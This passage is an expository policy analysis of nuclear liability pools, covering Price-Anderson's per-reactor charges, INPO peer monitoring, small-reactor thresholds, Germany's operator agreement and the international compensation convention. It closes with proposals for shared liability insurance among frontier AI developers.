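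Peach Bottom, a plant that the NRC ordered to shut down in 1987, shows how far INPO could go in pressing an operator to improve. INPO's inspectors had been reporting serious problems there since December 1984. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little, INPO inspected again, and its president wrote to the chief executive and met with the company's leaders. A later inspection still found many problems. After the NRC closed the plant, INPO assembled a panel of industry executives, who condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top managers lost their jobs in 1988. The company's peers helped to remove bad management, but only after the NRC had closed the plant, and more than three years after INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems.

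INPO's inspections also have limits. INPO visits each plant about every two years, so its teams almost certainly went to Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor head. Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented the damage.

The public does not see the ratings. Sillin's group recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the industry rejected the idea. INPO argues that confidentiality lets plant staff speak openly, and in 1993 it won a nine-year court battle with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader over releasing its assessments. Stoneturn Consultants think publishing the assessments would make INPO more powerful. The early reports support INPO's position, since wider circulation seems to have made their language more cautious. But secrecy means that people who live near a badly rated plant know less about it than its competitors do.

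### What the operators were afraid of

INPO shows that operators can monitor one another effectively, but the timing suggests that the shared charge didn't make them do it. Congress created the charge in December 1975, but operators didn't set up a body to inspect one another's plants in the three years before Three Mile Island. They founded INPO within nine months of that accident, even though it cost the secondary layer nothing.

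A defender of the peer-monitoring argument could reply that the accident made a large shared bill seem likely for the first time. It probably did, but it also drew attention to bigger threats. The table compares the shared charge with some of the other losses, using figures from Arceneaux and colleagues and from Dubin and Rothwell:

| Possible loss | Approximate cost | Could another company's accident cause it? |
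|---|---|---|
| Shared charge | At most $5 million per reactor | Yes |
| Shutdown of the whole industry | $1 million a day per reactor for replacement power | Yes |
| New safety systems required by the NRC | $17 million for the first plants to install them | Yes |
| Cleanup after a partial meltdown | $973 million | No |

The $1 million a day is the cost of replacing the power from an 850-megawatt reactor running at 70 percent of capacity, at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. At that price, a five-day shutdown would have cost as much as the maximum shared charge. Dubin and Rothwell assumed in their model that the control room displays, emergency procedures and response centers the NRC required after Three Mile Island cost $17 million. They expected that cost to fall as more plants made the changes.

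Operators could expect to save very little by monitoring one another. In the mid-1980s the NRC put the yearly chance of a core meltdown at 0.03 percent per reactor. An operator that persuaded another to cut this risk by a tenth at one reactor would have lowered its own expected charge by only $150 a year for each reactor it owned, even if every meltdown led to the full $5 million charge.

The charge is now much larger, but the same calculation with today's maximum still gives only about $4,700 a year. Even if INPO prevented every accident, its members would not recover their dues through lower retrospective premiums. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. On the assumptions used earlier, the secondary layer's expected costs are about $22.5 million a year for the whole industry, or $75 million if every core-damage accident used up the entire layer. Members must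 therefore be paying for something else, such as fewer shutdowns, better-trained staff and protection from the consequences of another Three Mile Island.

Dubin and Rothwell's model also suggests that raising an equal charge does little to improve an operator's own safety decisions. They calculated how long a profit-maximizing company would wait before installing the NRC's new safety systems. With a charge of $5 million it would wait 3.81 years, and with one of $105 million it would still wait 3.43 years. But if installing the systems earned the company a 30 percent discount on the $105 million charge, it would wait only 0.54 years.

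The discount matters more because it applies after an accident at any reactor. In an industry of 100 reactors, each with a 0.03 percent yearly chance of a meltdown, a discount of $31.5 million would be worth about $945,000 a year. Without it, the systems would reduce the company's expected charge by only about $3,000 a year. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that the systems would cut a plant's risk by a tenth, but small changes in those assumptions would not close the gap.

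The operators' own statements also suggest that they feared things other than the charge. Rees took his title from Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other utility executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Taylor and Wolak connect this remark to the danger of closure rather than to shared liability, since utilities can generate electricity in other ways and one accident could close every nuclear plant. Rees also found that operators wanted to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC.

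Ellis's testimony fits this explanation. He described a severe loss of public trust after Three Mile Island and said the industry canceled nearly 100 plants that were planned or under construction, although the accident was not the only reason. He gave five reasons for INPO's effectiveness: the involvement of chief executives, a focus on safety, industry support, accountability and independence. He also mentioned NEIL, but not the retrospective premium.

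The chemical industry has used peer pressure without a shared bill of this kind. It launched its Responsible Care safety program in 1985, after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites research suggesting that the program succeeded less because of formal penalties than because executives pressured their peers at industry meetings. A shared reputation can apparently be enough to start peer monitoring, though a shared bill might strengthen it.

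### What studies of ownership and safety can show

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In the early 1980s, the typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010 it produced more than 91 percent and usually had no automatic shutdowns. INPO's supporters often cite these figures, but Taylor and Wolak list several causes besides INPO, including changes at the NRC, mergers between owners, and prices that rewarded companies for keeping their reactors running.

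They also cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, who modeled how long reactors ran before an unplanned shutdown. The risk of a shutdown fell after Three Mile Island, and it fell most at the plants where it had been highest. One would expect this pattern if executives were pressing the worst performers to improve. But the NRC was pressing them too, and some plants with bad records before 1979 may just have been unlucky.

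Economists got a better comparison when, beginning in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to increase their profits. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors after they were sold with the change over the same period at reactors that were not sold. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new NRC rule.

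Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors also generated more electricity. In a shorter article about the research, she wrote more cautiously that safety had not become worse and might have improved. She argued that managers in a competitive market have their own reasons to avoid safety incidents, because deregulation left shareholders with more of the cost of a shutdown.

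This is good evidence that an operator's own losses can encourage safety. It is much weaker evidence about shared liability, because a sale did not change what a reactor's owner would owe the pool. Some reactors now belong to limited liability companies. According to Faure and Vanden Borre, ANI requires these companies to provide a guarantee from a parent or affiliate with enough assets to pay the charge, so going bankrupt should not let them escape it.

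Some of the improvement could still have come from shared liability, because many of the buyers already owned other reactors, and an owner with more reactors pays more of each shared bill. But a larger owner can also spread good management across its plants and spend more on specialists. Comparing sold reactors with unsold ones can't separate these effects.

The method might also miss effective peer monitoring. If the new owners pressed every other operator to improve, the unsold reactors would have become safer too, and the comparison would have left out that part of the benefit.

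Researchers can't isolate the effect of shared liability because every reactor faces the same charge. The 1988 increase in the maximum charge also applied to every reactor at once. By then INPO had been rating plants for several years, and most of its long dispute with Peach Bottom's owner had taken place under the earlier $5 million maximum.

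## Small, modular and closed reactors under the per-reactor rule

An equal charge per reactor costs the most per megawatt for the smallest reactors. The smallest now operating in the United States are the two at Prairie Island in Minnesota, at about 520 MWe each, and the largest is Grand Gulf in Mississippi, at about 1,400 MWe. At the maximum charge of $158 million per reactor, Prairie Island's owner would pay about $304,000 per MWe and Grand Gulf's owners about $113,000.

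Capacity is a rough guide to how much harm a reactor could do, because a more powerful core generally holds more radioactive material. If damage were proportional to capacity and all reactors were equally likely to have an accident, Grand Gulf would add about 2.7 times as much to the pool's expected costs as one Prairie Island reactor. But Prairie Island is much closer to a big city, so capacity alone may understate the damage an accident there would cause.

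These differences are small compared with those in borderline cases, where Congress had to decide what counts as a reactor.

### Below 100 MWe

Under the U.S. Code, a reactor joins the secondary layer only if its rated capacity is at least 100 MWe. The operator of a 99 MWe reactor therefore owes the pool nothing, while the operator of a stand-alone 100 MWe reactor owes up to $158 million. That is $1.58 million per MWe, or 14 times Grand Gulf's rate. At the power price assumed earlier, a 100 MWe reactor running all year would earn about $26 million, and a full annual installment would take $24.7 million of that. Grand Gulf would earn about $368 million against the same installment.

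Reactors below the threshold carry less private insurance, and the federal government provides further cover. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, sets out the amounts in its 2024 *Position Statement #54*. A reactor between 10 megawatts of thermal power and 100 MWe needs $4.5 million to $74 million of insurance, depending on its thermal power and the population around it. Reactors below 10 thermal megawatts need $1 million to $2.5 million. The NRC then indemnifies the licensee for up to $500 million more.

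This is the same kind of federal promise that Congress phased out for large reactors. It still shrinks by a dollar for every dollar of required insurance above $60 million, so a reactor with $74 million of insurance gets $486 million from the government. The insurance and the federal money total $560 million, the same amount Congress provided in 1957, with no adjustment for inflation. After an accident at a large reactor, victims could receive up to $16.3 billion, about 29 times as much.

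The indemnity fee is still $30 per thermal megawatt, so the operator of a 250-megawatt (thermal) reactor would pay $7,500 a year. That covers the government's expected cost only if the yearly chance of an accident that uses up a $500 million indemnity is below about 1 in 67,000. A good small design may well have a lower chance than that, but the standard fee depends on the reactor's power, not on how likely an accident is.

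### The combination rule of 2005

Some companies want to build plants from several small reactors, called modules, instead of one large reactor. Under the original rule, a plant with thirteen 100 MWe modules would have owed thirteen shares, or about $2.1 billion at today's maximum, while a single 1,300 MWe reactor owed one share.

Congress changed this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Two or more reactors on one site now count as a single reactor if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 MWe and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 MWe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations and Elimination of Antitrust Reviews* (2005) says the change was meant to make small modular reactors economically feasible while keeping an "equitable obligation" to provide money for the public.

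The rule makes sense if a small reactor causes proportionately less damage. Suppose a large reactor has a yearly chance p of an accident costing L. If thirteen modules each have the same chance of an accident, but each accident costs only L / 13, the expected cost of the whole plant is:

13 × p × (L / 13) = pL

One share is then the right number. It would be too few if an accident at one module tended to spread to the rest, because an accident costing L could start at any of the thirteen modules.

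The table applies the rules to several possible plants, with two existing sizes for comparison:

| Plant | Total capacity | Shares | Maximum charge | Charge per MWe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1,400 MWe reactor | 1,400 MWe | 1 | $158 million | $113,000 |
| One 520 MWe reactor | 520 MWe | 1 | $158 million | $304,000 |
| One 300 MWe reactor | 300 MWe | 1 | $158 million | $527,000 |
| Four 300 MWe reactors | 1,200 MWe | 1 | $158 million | $132,000 |
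| Five 300 MWe reactors | 1,500 MWe | Probably 2 | $316 million | $211,000 |
| Four 310 MWe reactors | 1,240 MWe | 4 | $632 million | $510,000 |
| Twelve 77 MWe reactors | 924 MWe | 0 | None | None |

Five 300 MWe reactors are together too large to form one combination. Four of them could still form one, and the fifth would owe its own share, but Congress did not specify how to divide such a site. If the NRC refused to split the group, the owner would owe five shares, or $790 million.

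Four 310 MWe reactors owe four times as much as four 300 MWe reactors, although they have only 3 percent more capacity. The 300 MWe ceiling also matters for TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, which received what the NRC calls the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. Its reactor is designed to produce 345 MWe, so a second unit on the site would owe a second full share.

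The strangest case, in the last row, is a plant of twelve 77 MWe modules designed by the American company NuScale, which can share a building. Each module is below the threshold, and the combination rule applies only to reactors of at least 100 MWe, so on the wording of the statute the plant would owe the pool nothing. The limit on liability applies to each accident, however many modules are involved. If an earthquake damaged all twelve at once, victims would have at most about $560 million unless Congress provided more, compared with $16.3 billion for an accident at a single reactor with the same total capacity of 924 MWe.

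A designer therefore has a financial reason to keep a reactor just below 100 MWe, or to put several units of 100 to 300 MWe on one site. Neither choice necessarily makes the plant safer. Twelve modules might be safer than one big reactor, since a small core is easier to cool, but the exemption doesn't depend on whether they are.

### How a closed reactor leaves

A reactor stays in the insurance pool for a time after it shuts down for good, because its used fuel is still hot and sits under water. If the water drained before the fuel had cooled enough, the metal tubes around the fuel could catch fire and release radiation over a wide area.

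Callan (1997), in *Changes to the Financial Protection Requirements for Permanently Shutdown Nuclear Power Reactors*, asked the NRC's commissioners to propose a rule that would reduce a closed reactor's insurance as this danger passed. At the time, a large reactor needed $200 million of primary insurance. The proposal had four stages:

| Condition of the closed reactor | Primary insurance | Still in the secondary layer? |
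|---|---|---|
| Fuel could burn if the pool drained | $200 million | Yes |
| Fuel has cooled enough not to burn | $100 million | No |
| No fuel left in the pool | $50 million | No |
| Less than 1,000 gallons of radioactive liquid left | $25 million | No |

Participation in the secondary layer depended on whether the tubes would stay below 565°C without water. Before they had cooled that far, Callan explained, an accident could be about as bad as severe damage to the core of an operating reactor. After that, harm off site would be negligible, but the owner would still need insurance against lawsuits, which can be expensive even when the plaintiffs lose.

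The NRC comes closest to basing membership in the secondary layer on hazard when it lets a closed reactor leave once its fuel has cooled enough. Hazard affects only whether a reactor stays in the layer, not how much it owes, so a closed reactor whose fuel has almost cooled enough owes the same as Grand Gulf, a large operating reactor.

The regulations of 1997 made no allowance for closed reactors, so each owner had to ask for an exemption. In March 2022, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed another rule to replace that process, covering financial protection among other things. It justified the proposal by the much lower risk at closed reactors. In February 2026, the NRC expected to publish the final rule at the end of August, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026).

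San Onofre Unit 1 closed in 1992, and its owner has since dismantled most of it. Nothing there could cause an accident on the scale of a meltdown, but the unit is still in the pool, probably because a closed reactor stays in until the NRC exempts it and the owner apparently never obtained an exemption. The owner would therefore owe up to $158 million for a meltdown at someone else's plant. Counting the unit adds about 1 percent to the money available to victims and almost nothing to the pool's risk, so the other owners have no reason to object.

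When a closed reactor does leave the shared insurance, the government takes back a little of the risk. A reactor with $100 million of insurance would apparently come under the federal indemnity for small reactors, for up to $460 million, though a claim that large would be very unlikely by then.

### Closures, restarts and the money available

A closure removes one share, whatever the reactor's size or risk. If ten reactors left a pool of 95, the combined coverage of the two layers would fall from $15.5 billion to $13.9 billion before any surcharge. After an accident with $5 billion in claims, each remaining reactor would owe $52.9 million instead of $47.4 million.

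For decades, closed reactors left the insurance pool and did not return. The NRC then approved Palisades' return to operational status, the first time it had done so for a plant that was being decommissioned. Constellation announced in 2024 that it would restart the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, and NextEra Energy announced in 2025 that it would restart Duane Arnold in Iowa.

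If all three joined the 95 reactors that the NRC counted in July 2025, the two layers would hold about $16 billion, and the charge per reactor for a $5 billion accident would fall to $45.9 million. If the three were exactly as risky as the average reactor, accidents would become slightly more frequent as the charge for each one fell, so an existing owner's expected charge would not change. If they were riskier, perhaps because their equipment had stood idle for years, the other owners would pay more on average and could not recover the difference from the three reactors' owners. The other owners would have to rely on the NRC's inspections before each restart.

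### Rules for new designs

In 2021 Arceneaux and colleagues saw no need to change the Act for new designs. Congress kept the 100 MWe threshold and the combination rule when it renewed the Act in 2024. The renewal's main substantive changes concerned the Department of Energy's contractors and accidents abroad.

The American Nuclear Society supports the Act as renewed. It warns that a lapse would make new reactors, including those below 100 MWe, harder to license, and it doesn't ask for charges that reflect a design's safety. This position makes sense because developers of small reactors already avoid the pool or share one charge among several units, and a debate over risk could threaten both advantages.

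Insurance could still be an obstacle for them. In *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, an insurance broker's account of the market, Rispoli (2026) warns that nuclear cover is in limited supply and that developers need to approach underwriters early. He points out that existing requirements were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. He expects that regulators and insurers may take more account of risk when they set insurance levels for small or unusual designs.

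The NRC has begun to do this in its licensing rules. In May 2026 it proposed a faster route for microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and for other reactors with similar risks. To qualify, a reactor would have to keep the radiation dose to anyone off site within 1 rem, according to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). That is roughly three years of natural background radiation for an average American. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, named after the proposed rule, calls the proposal a test of whether the NRC can match regulatory burden to actual risk.

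The president's May 2025 executive order set a November 2026 deadline for the final rule. In September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave January 26, 2027, as the expected date.

The proposal would also amend Part 140, the NRC's regulations on financial protection. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists one other proposed rule that would do so, on nuclear materials. Power Magazine describes that rule as covering matters outside the reactor license, such as reprocessing used fuel.

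The NRC can still adjust the required private insurance for hazard, but only for reactors below the threshold. It once could do the same with the secondary layer's charges. It could require more insurance from a riskier microreactor and less from a safer one, but this would mostly move costs between insurers and the government. If the NRC required $500 million of private insurance, the government's indemnity would shrink to $60 million, and victims would still have $560 million available.

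This could matter if microreactors become common. The NRC's cost estimate for the proposal assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. Reactors of the size the proposal describes would be too small for the pool, so the industry could grow to many more reactors than today without adding any money to the secondary layer. The government would be promising up to $500 million for an accident at any of them. The dose limit makes that promise cheaper than it sounds, provided the safety analyses behind each license are right.

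Only an act of Congress could make such an adjustment for a new reactor above the threshold. As a matter of policy, the NRC expects advanced reactors to have wider safety margins or simpler, more reliable ways of staying safe. Suppose one joined the 95 reactors in the pool and was 100 times less likely than average to have an accident. On the assumptions used earlier, it would add about $2,400 a year to the pool's expected costs, but its expected charge would be about $234,000. If bad management instead made the same reactor ten times as likely as average to have an accident, it would add about $2.4 million a year, and its expected charge would rise to only $259,000.

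## Pools that divide costs by capacity or risk: Germany and the international compensation convention

A nuclear pool can divide costs by capacity or risk instead of charging every reactor equally. Germany's plant owners agreed to shares based on how powerful their reactors were, and an international convention divides a similar bill among countries mainly by nuclear capacity. In 2007 Congress ordered a risk-based formula for charging American companies that supply nuclear plants abroad, but the Department of Energy had not finished it by 2021.

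### The German operators' agreement

Arceneaux and colleagues listed the ten countries that, after the United States, had the most private money available for victims of a nuclear accident. Of the ten, only Germany had a program similar to the American secondary layer.

German law requires operators to have cover of up to €2.5 billion for each accident, of which insurance provides the first €255.6 million. In 2001 the parent companies of the country's nuclear plants agreed to guarantee the other €2,244.4 million, according to EnBW, one of those companies. They based each reactor's share on the square root of its thermal power, T:

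share of reactor i = √T_i / (√T_1 + √T_2 + … + √T_n)

A company's share is the sum of its reactors' shares, adjusted for any that it only partly owns. Each reactor's share is proportional to the square root of its power, so a reactor four times as powerful as another adds twice as much to its owner's bill. An equal split would charge the same for both reactors, and a split in proportion to power would charge four times as much for the larger one. The square root may have been a compromise between companies that preferred one or the other.

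The German agreement also differs from the American pool in that the liable operator and its parent company must pay all they can before the other companies owe anything. If the others pay, they can try to recover the money from the operator, although victims' claims come first. German operators have unlimited liability, so the €2.5 billion is the amount they must have available, not a limit on what they can owe.

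Suppose an accident led to €1.5 billion in claims. After the insurance paid out, about €1,244 million would remain. If the parent company could pay that, the other companies would pay nothing. If it could pay only €500 million, they would have to help cover the remaining €744 million. In the American pool, a one-reactor company at fault would pay only about 1 percent of the claims above the insurance. The German companies therefore keep most of the financial incentive to prevent accidents, although their shares of the pool's costs don't depend on safety.

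This arrangement is weak because it relies on very few companies. *Managing Risk and Dealing with Uncertainty* (Binder, 2011), a thesis on German nuclear policy, points out that insolvency is a bigger concern with four guarantors than in the American pool. The companies could also change or end the agreement more easily than a law, because it is a private contract.

Binder explains that a pool can divide costs by each member's level of activity or by how careful it is. He thinks German plants were similar enough that differences in care hardly mattered. This argument is less convincing for the American pool, because ANI finds enough difference between plants' operating records to adjust their premiums.

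Germany's last reactors closed in 2023, but the agreement continues. The companies extended it in late 2021, and EnBW's share is 17.796 percent from 2022 to the end of 2029. EnBW would owe up to about €399 million for one accident, plus 5 percent for the cost of settling claims.

A closed plant needs much less cover once its fuel is gone. The minimum for a plant without fuel rods is now €70 million. In 2023 the authorities required €70 million for EnBW's closed plant at Obrigheim and €80 million for the two closed reactors at Philippsburg. Ordinary insurance could cover either amount, so these sites should no longer need the other companies' guarantee. In September 2022, when one of the two reactors at Neckarwestheim was still running, the authorities required the full €2.5 billion there.

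### How the Convention divides a bill among countries

Countries adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage in 1997, and it took effect in 2015. After an accident, the country where it happened must make available at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. That amount was worth about $462 million in July 2014. If it isn't enough, the member countries contribute to an international fund.

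Before any cap, country i owes this many SDRs:

300 × M_i + (u_i / U) × 30 × M

M_i is the thermal capacity of the country's reactors in megawatts, and M is the total for all members. u_i is the country's United Nations assessment rate, the percentage of the UN's regular budget that it pays, and U is the sum of the members' rates. The first part of the formula charges each country for its nuclear capacity. The second adds 10 percent to the total and divides that amount among the members according to their UN rates, which mostly reflect national income.

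The Department of Energy calculated a US share in the Federal Register (2014). It assumed that the Convention had six members with a combined capacity of 450,000 megawatts, including 307,000 in the United States. At the exchange rate of the time, the charge of 300 SDRs per megawatt was $462, so the US payment for capacity would be $141.8 million. The extra 10 percent would be $20.8 million for all six countries. The United States would owe 60 percent of that, or $12.5 million, because its UN rate was 22 percent and the six countries' rates totaled 36.62 percent. Its total payment would be $154.3 million.

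The Convention also caps what a country owes for an accident elsewhere. In this example, the cap was 30 percent of the six countries' combined $228.7 million, so the United States would have paid only $68.6 million. The cap rises as more nuclear capacity comes under the Convention. With 30 members and 1 million megawatts, it would be $183 million, and the United States would owe its full formula amount of $154.8 million.

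Arceneaux and colleagues explain that the cap was meant to protect the United States from a disproportionate burden, especially before many other large nuclear countries joined. In the six-member example, the United States has 68 percent of the capacity, but the cap limits its share to 30 percent of the calculated total. The countries' bargaining had a large effect on the bill, even though the formula is simple.

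The formula is easy to apply because members must supply a list of their reactors, and UN rates are public. But a country can't lower its contribution by making its reactors safer. If the cap doesn't apply, closing a 3,000-megawatt (thermal) reactor cuts the country's contribution to any future payout by about $1.4 million, however safe the reactor was.

### The risk formula for American suppliers

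Congress decided that nuclear suppliers should pay the American contribution for accidents abroad that Price-Anderson doesn't cover. Suppliers benefit from the Convention because it makes the plant's operator responsible for damages. Without it, an American company that sold a faulty part to a foreign plant could face unlimited liability.

Section 934 of the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 sets up a pool for this purpose. As in the secondary layer, companies pay only after an accident, but their shares must follow a "risk-informed assessment formula." Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Energy had three years from December 19, 2007, to issue the formula and must determine it again every five years after that.

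The department missed the first deadline and proposed a rule with two versions in December 2014. One would weight a company's sales according to the part of the nuclear industry it supplied. The other would weight them by product. Sales of the items most likely to contribute to a serious accident would count double, and sales of less critical items would count once. Each company's share would be its weighted sales divided by the total for all suppliers in the pool.

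In the department's example, a company has sold $4 million of the more critical items and $2 million of the others. Its weighted sales are $10 million:

(2 × $4 million) + (1 × $2 million) = $10 million

If all suppliers together have weighted sales of $500 million, the company's share is 2 percent, and it owes $3 million of a $150 million bill.

This is only a rough measure of risk, because it depends on what a company sells and at what price, not on how well the products are made. If the company made its critical items safer and raised their price, so that the same quantity sold for $5 million instead of $4 million, its weighted sales would rise to $12 million and its bill to about $3.6 million.

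### Suppliers' objections and the missing rule

Eleven organizations had commented when the department asked for advice in 2010. All supported the Convention, but several objected to making suppliers pay or doubted that the department could divide the cost fairly. They worried that the charge would put American exporters at a disadvantage. Many said nobody had the data to assess the risks, although few suggested ratings of their own.

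Parts makers also said they often couldn't tell whether a customer had built their product into something for a foreign plant. The department responded by proposing to charge only the company that obtained the export license or authorization. That company could then negotiate with its suppliers to recover some of the cost.

Several commenters also disagreed with the department about how far back to count sales. They suggested a rolling period, such as the five years before an accident. The department wanted to count the more critical items from 1960, because many foreign plants were old and recent exporters might have had nothing to do with them. This would be fairer, but the department acknowledged that companies might struggle to find records that old.

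The Contractors International Group on Nuclear Liability (CIGNL), which represents major American suppliers, wanted a limit of $5 million per company. CIGNL (2010) argued that this would spread a large bill across the industry instead of overburdening one part of it. At least 30 companies would then have to contribute to a $150 million bill. A company with 10 percent of the weighted sales would owe $5 million instead of $15 million, the same as a company with 4 percent. A low limit would therefore make the largest suppliers pay equal charges again.

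After publishing the proposal, the department announced a public workshop on collecting the data, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation*. It had still not issued a final rule when Arceneaux and colleagues wrote their report in 2021, more than ten years after the first deadline. As of November 2025, the U.S. Code still required one.

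The delay is weak evidence that the NRC couldn't run a risk-based pool for reactors. Much of the argument was about which companies counted as suppliers and what they had sold, and the Department of Energy would have had to decide who counted as a supplier even for an equal charge. The NRC already knows who owns every reactor, and it has inspection results and risk models for them. The department also had little reason to hurry, because the United States would need the money only after a large accident abroad, and suppliers had even less reason because they would be the ones paying.

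But the delay shows how hard it is for an agency to defend a formula when Congress tells it to consider risk without setting the weights. The department could explain why a critical item should count for more than a less critical one, but it would have found it harder to explain why it should count exactly twice as much. Even a final rule would not have proved that such a formula works, because the formula would not be tested until companies received a bill.

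### Equal, capacity-based and risk-based shares compared

Suppose three reactors have to share a $100 million bill. Reactor A has 1,000 megawatts of thermal capacity, and B and C have 4,000 each. A and B are equally likely to have an accident, but C is five times as likely. If damage is proportional to capacity, the four methods give these charges:

| Method | A (small, safer) | B (large, safer) | C (large, riskier) |
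|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| Square root of capacity | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Capacity | $11.1 million | $44.4 million | $44.4 million |
| Risk | $4 million | $16 million | $80 million |

Charging by capacity is fairer to A than charging equal shares, but worse for B. Under equal shares, B already pays more than its risk justifies, and a capacity charge adds $11 million. The owner of a large, well-run reactor might therefore prefer equal shares to a reform based only on size.

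Charging by capacity would avoid having to decide what counts as one reactor. If a company replaced a large reactor with four, each a quarter of its size, it would owe four times as much under equal shares with no special rule for small modules, twice as much under the German formula, and the same amount under a capacity charge. The NRC would no longer need to count several small modules as one reactor. If the smallest reactors also had to join, a reactor developer would gain nothing by keeping each module just below 100 MWe.

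Only the risk-based method rewards C's owner for making the reactor safer. If the owner halved C's chance of an accident, C's share of a $100 million bill would fall from $80 million to about $67 million. Under the other three methods, its share would stay the same.

Risk-based shares need more data, but not as much as risk-based premiums paid in advance. An insurer that charges in advance has to estimate how likely an accident is. Binder points out that members of a pool need to know only how their risks compare. If every reactor's estimated risk were ten times too high, the shares would not change, because each reactor's risk and the total would rise by the same proportion. The lack of large accidents is therefore a weaker argument against risk-based shares than against risk-based premiums.

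Mistakes about one reactor would still matter. If C were really only twice as likely as the others to have an accident, its correct share would be about $62 million, and the pool would be overcharging it by $18 million. Its owner would have good reason to dispute the estimate. A capacity charge would be much harder to dispute, because a reactor's license states its thermal power.

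## Proposals for a shared liability pool among frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, like nuclear power companies in the 1950s, could cause far more damage than insurers will cover. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of insurance, and specialist AI policies stop at $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Hurricane Katrina, by comparison, caused an estimated $125 billion of damage.

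Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay all the damages a court might award against it. Such a company has too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, since it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for one, leaving victims without full compensation. Several writers want to address these problems with arrangements like those in nuclear insurance. They describe the layers of funding in some detail, but most say much less about how developers would divide the shared costs.

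### Making other developers pay the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) makes the proposal closest to the nuclear industry's secondary layer. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, every other frontier developer would have to help pay the rest. Ordinary liability law would still decide whether the first developer was responsible. The article doesn't define which companies count as frontier developers or cap what they could owe.

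If a developer worth $30 billion caused $100 billion of damage today, it would lose everything and victims would be $70 billion short. Under Friedman's rule it would still lose everything, but its competitors would owe victims the remaining $70 billion. The developer's incentive to be careful would therefore stay about the same, whereas equal shares change a reactor owner's incentive.

Friedman also considers having the other developers pay before the responsible one is bankrupt, for example if it were close to a safety breakthrough. This would weaken the responsible developer's incentive to prevent accidents. If the others took over once damages passed $10 billion, the developer in the example would lose $10 billion instead of $30 billion. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans, which would restore some of the incentive if the developer could ever repay them.

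The model for this rule is the state insurance guaranty association, which pays policyholders' claims, within limits, when an insurer fails. Insurers must belong to the association in each state where they sell the types of insurance it covers. Most associations collect the money after a failure by charging the surviving insurers in proportion to the premiums they wrote in that state. State law usually caps the annual charge at 1 or 2 percent of those premiums. An insurer with 10 percent of the premiums would pay $5 million toward a $50 million shortfall, regardless of how well it was run.

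Friedman borrows the trigger from these associations but would divide the cost differently. Each developer would pay in proportion to its riskiness, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks using a formula that includes measures of risk. The suggested measures for AI are computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models, and revenue from AI products.

These measures mostly reflect size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share as before, unless the formula also counted testing. It could lower its share by building models with fewer parameters, but that wouldn't necessarily make them safer. Friedman similarly warns that a regulation based on parameter counts could miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. A formula that used only these measures would work like the capacity-based charges in Germany's nuclear pool.

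Members would have more reason to monitor each other than in the nuclear pool because there would be so few of them. Suppose an audit cut the yearly chance of that $70 billion shortfall by 1 in 10,000. The expected saving would be $7 million a year. A competitor responsible for a quarter of the bill would keep $1.75 million of that, compared with about $74,000 if it had one share in 95. This incentive might lead developers to agree on audits or share safety tools, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that they could do so without legal risk.

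But a quarter of the shortfall is $17.5 billion, which could bankrupt the competitor too. The article doesn't address whether the remaining developers would then have to pay its share. Guaranty associations and the Price-Anderson Act both limit this danger by capping each member's payments, but the caps leave some victims unpaid after a very large loss. An AI pool would also have to choose between the risk of bankrupting its members and the risk of leaving victims unpaid.

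### Mandatory insurance and a developers' mutual

Trout also draws on nuclear history to argue that AI developers should be required to insure themselves before a disaster. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for what Trout calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The liability would also be exclusive, so a hospital or bank that used the model would not be liable for the same harm.

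Trout would cap the liability well above what a developer could pay from its own assets. The cap would make insurance possible, and the insurance would provide more money than an uninsured developer could. Trout thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would lead developers to do less, but not to take more care. The proposal has no rule for dividing a shared bill because each developer would buy its own policy.

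Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), proposes that the insurance requirement apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer. A developer couldn't use a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only itself, because a captive would do little to check its owner.

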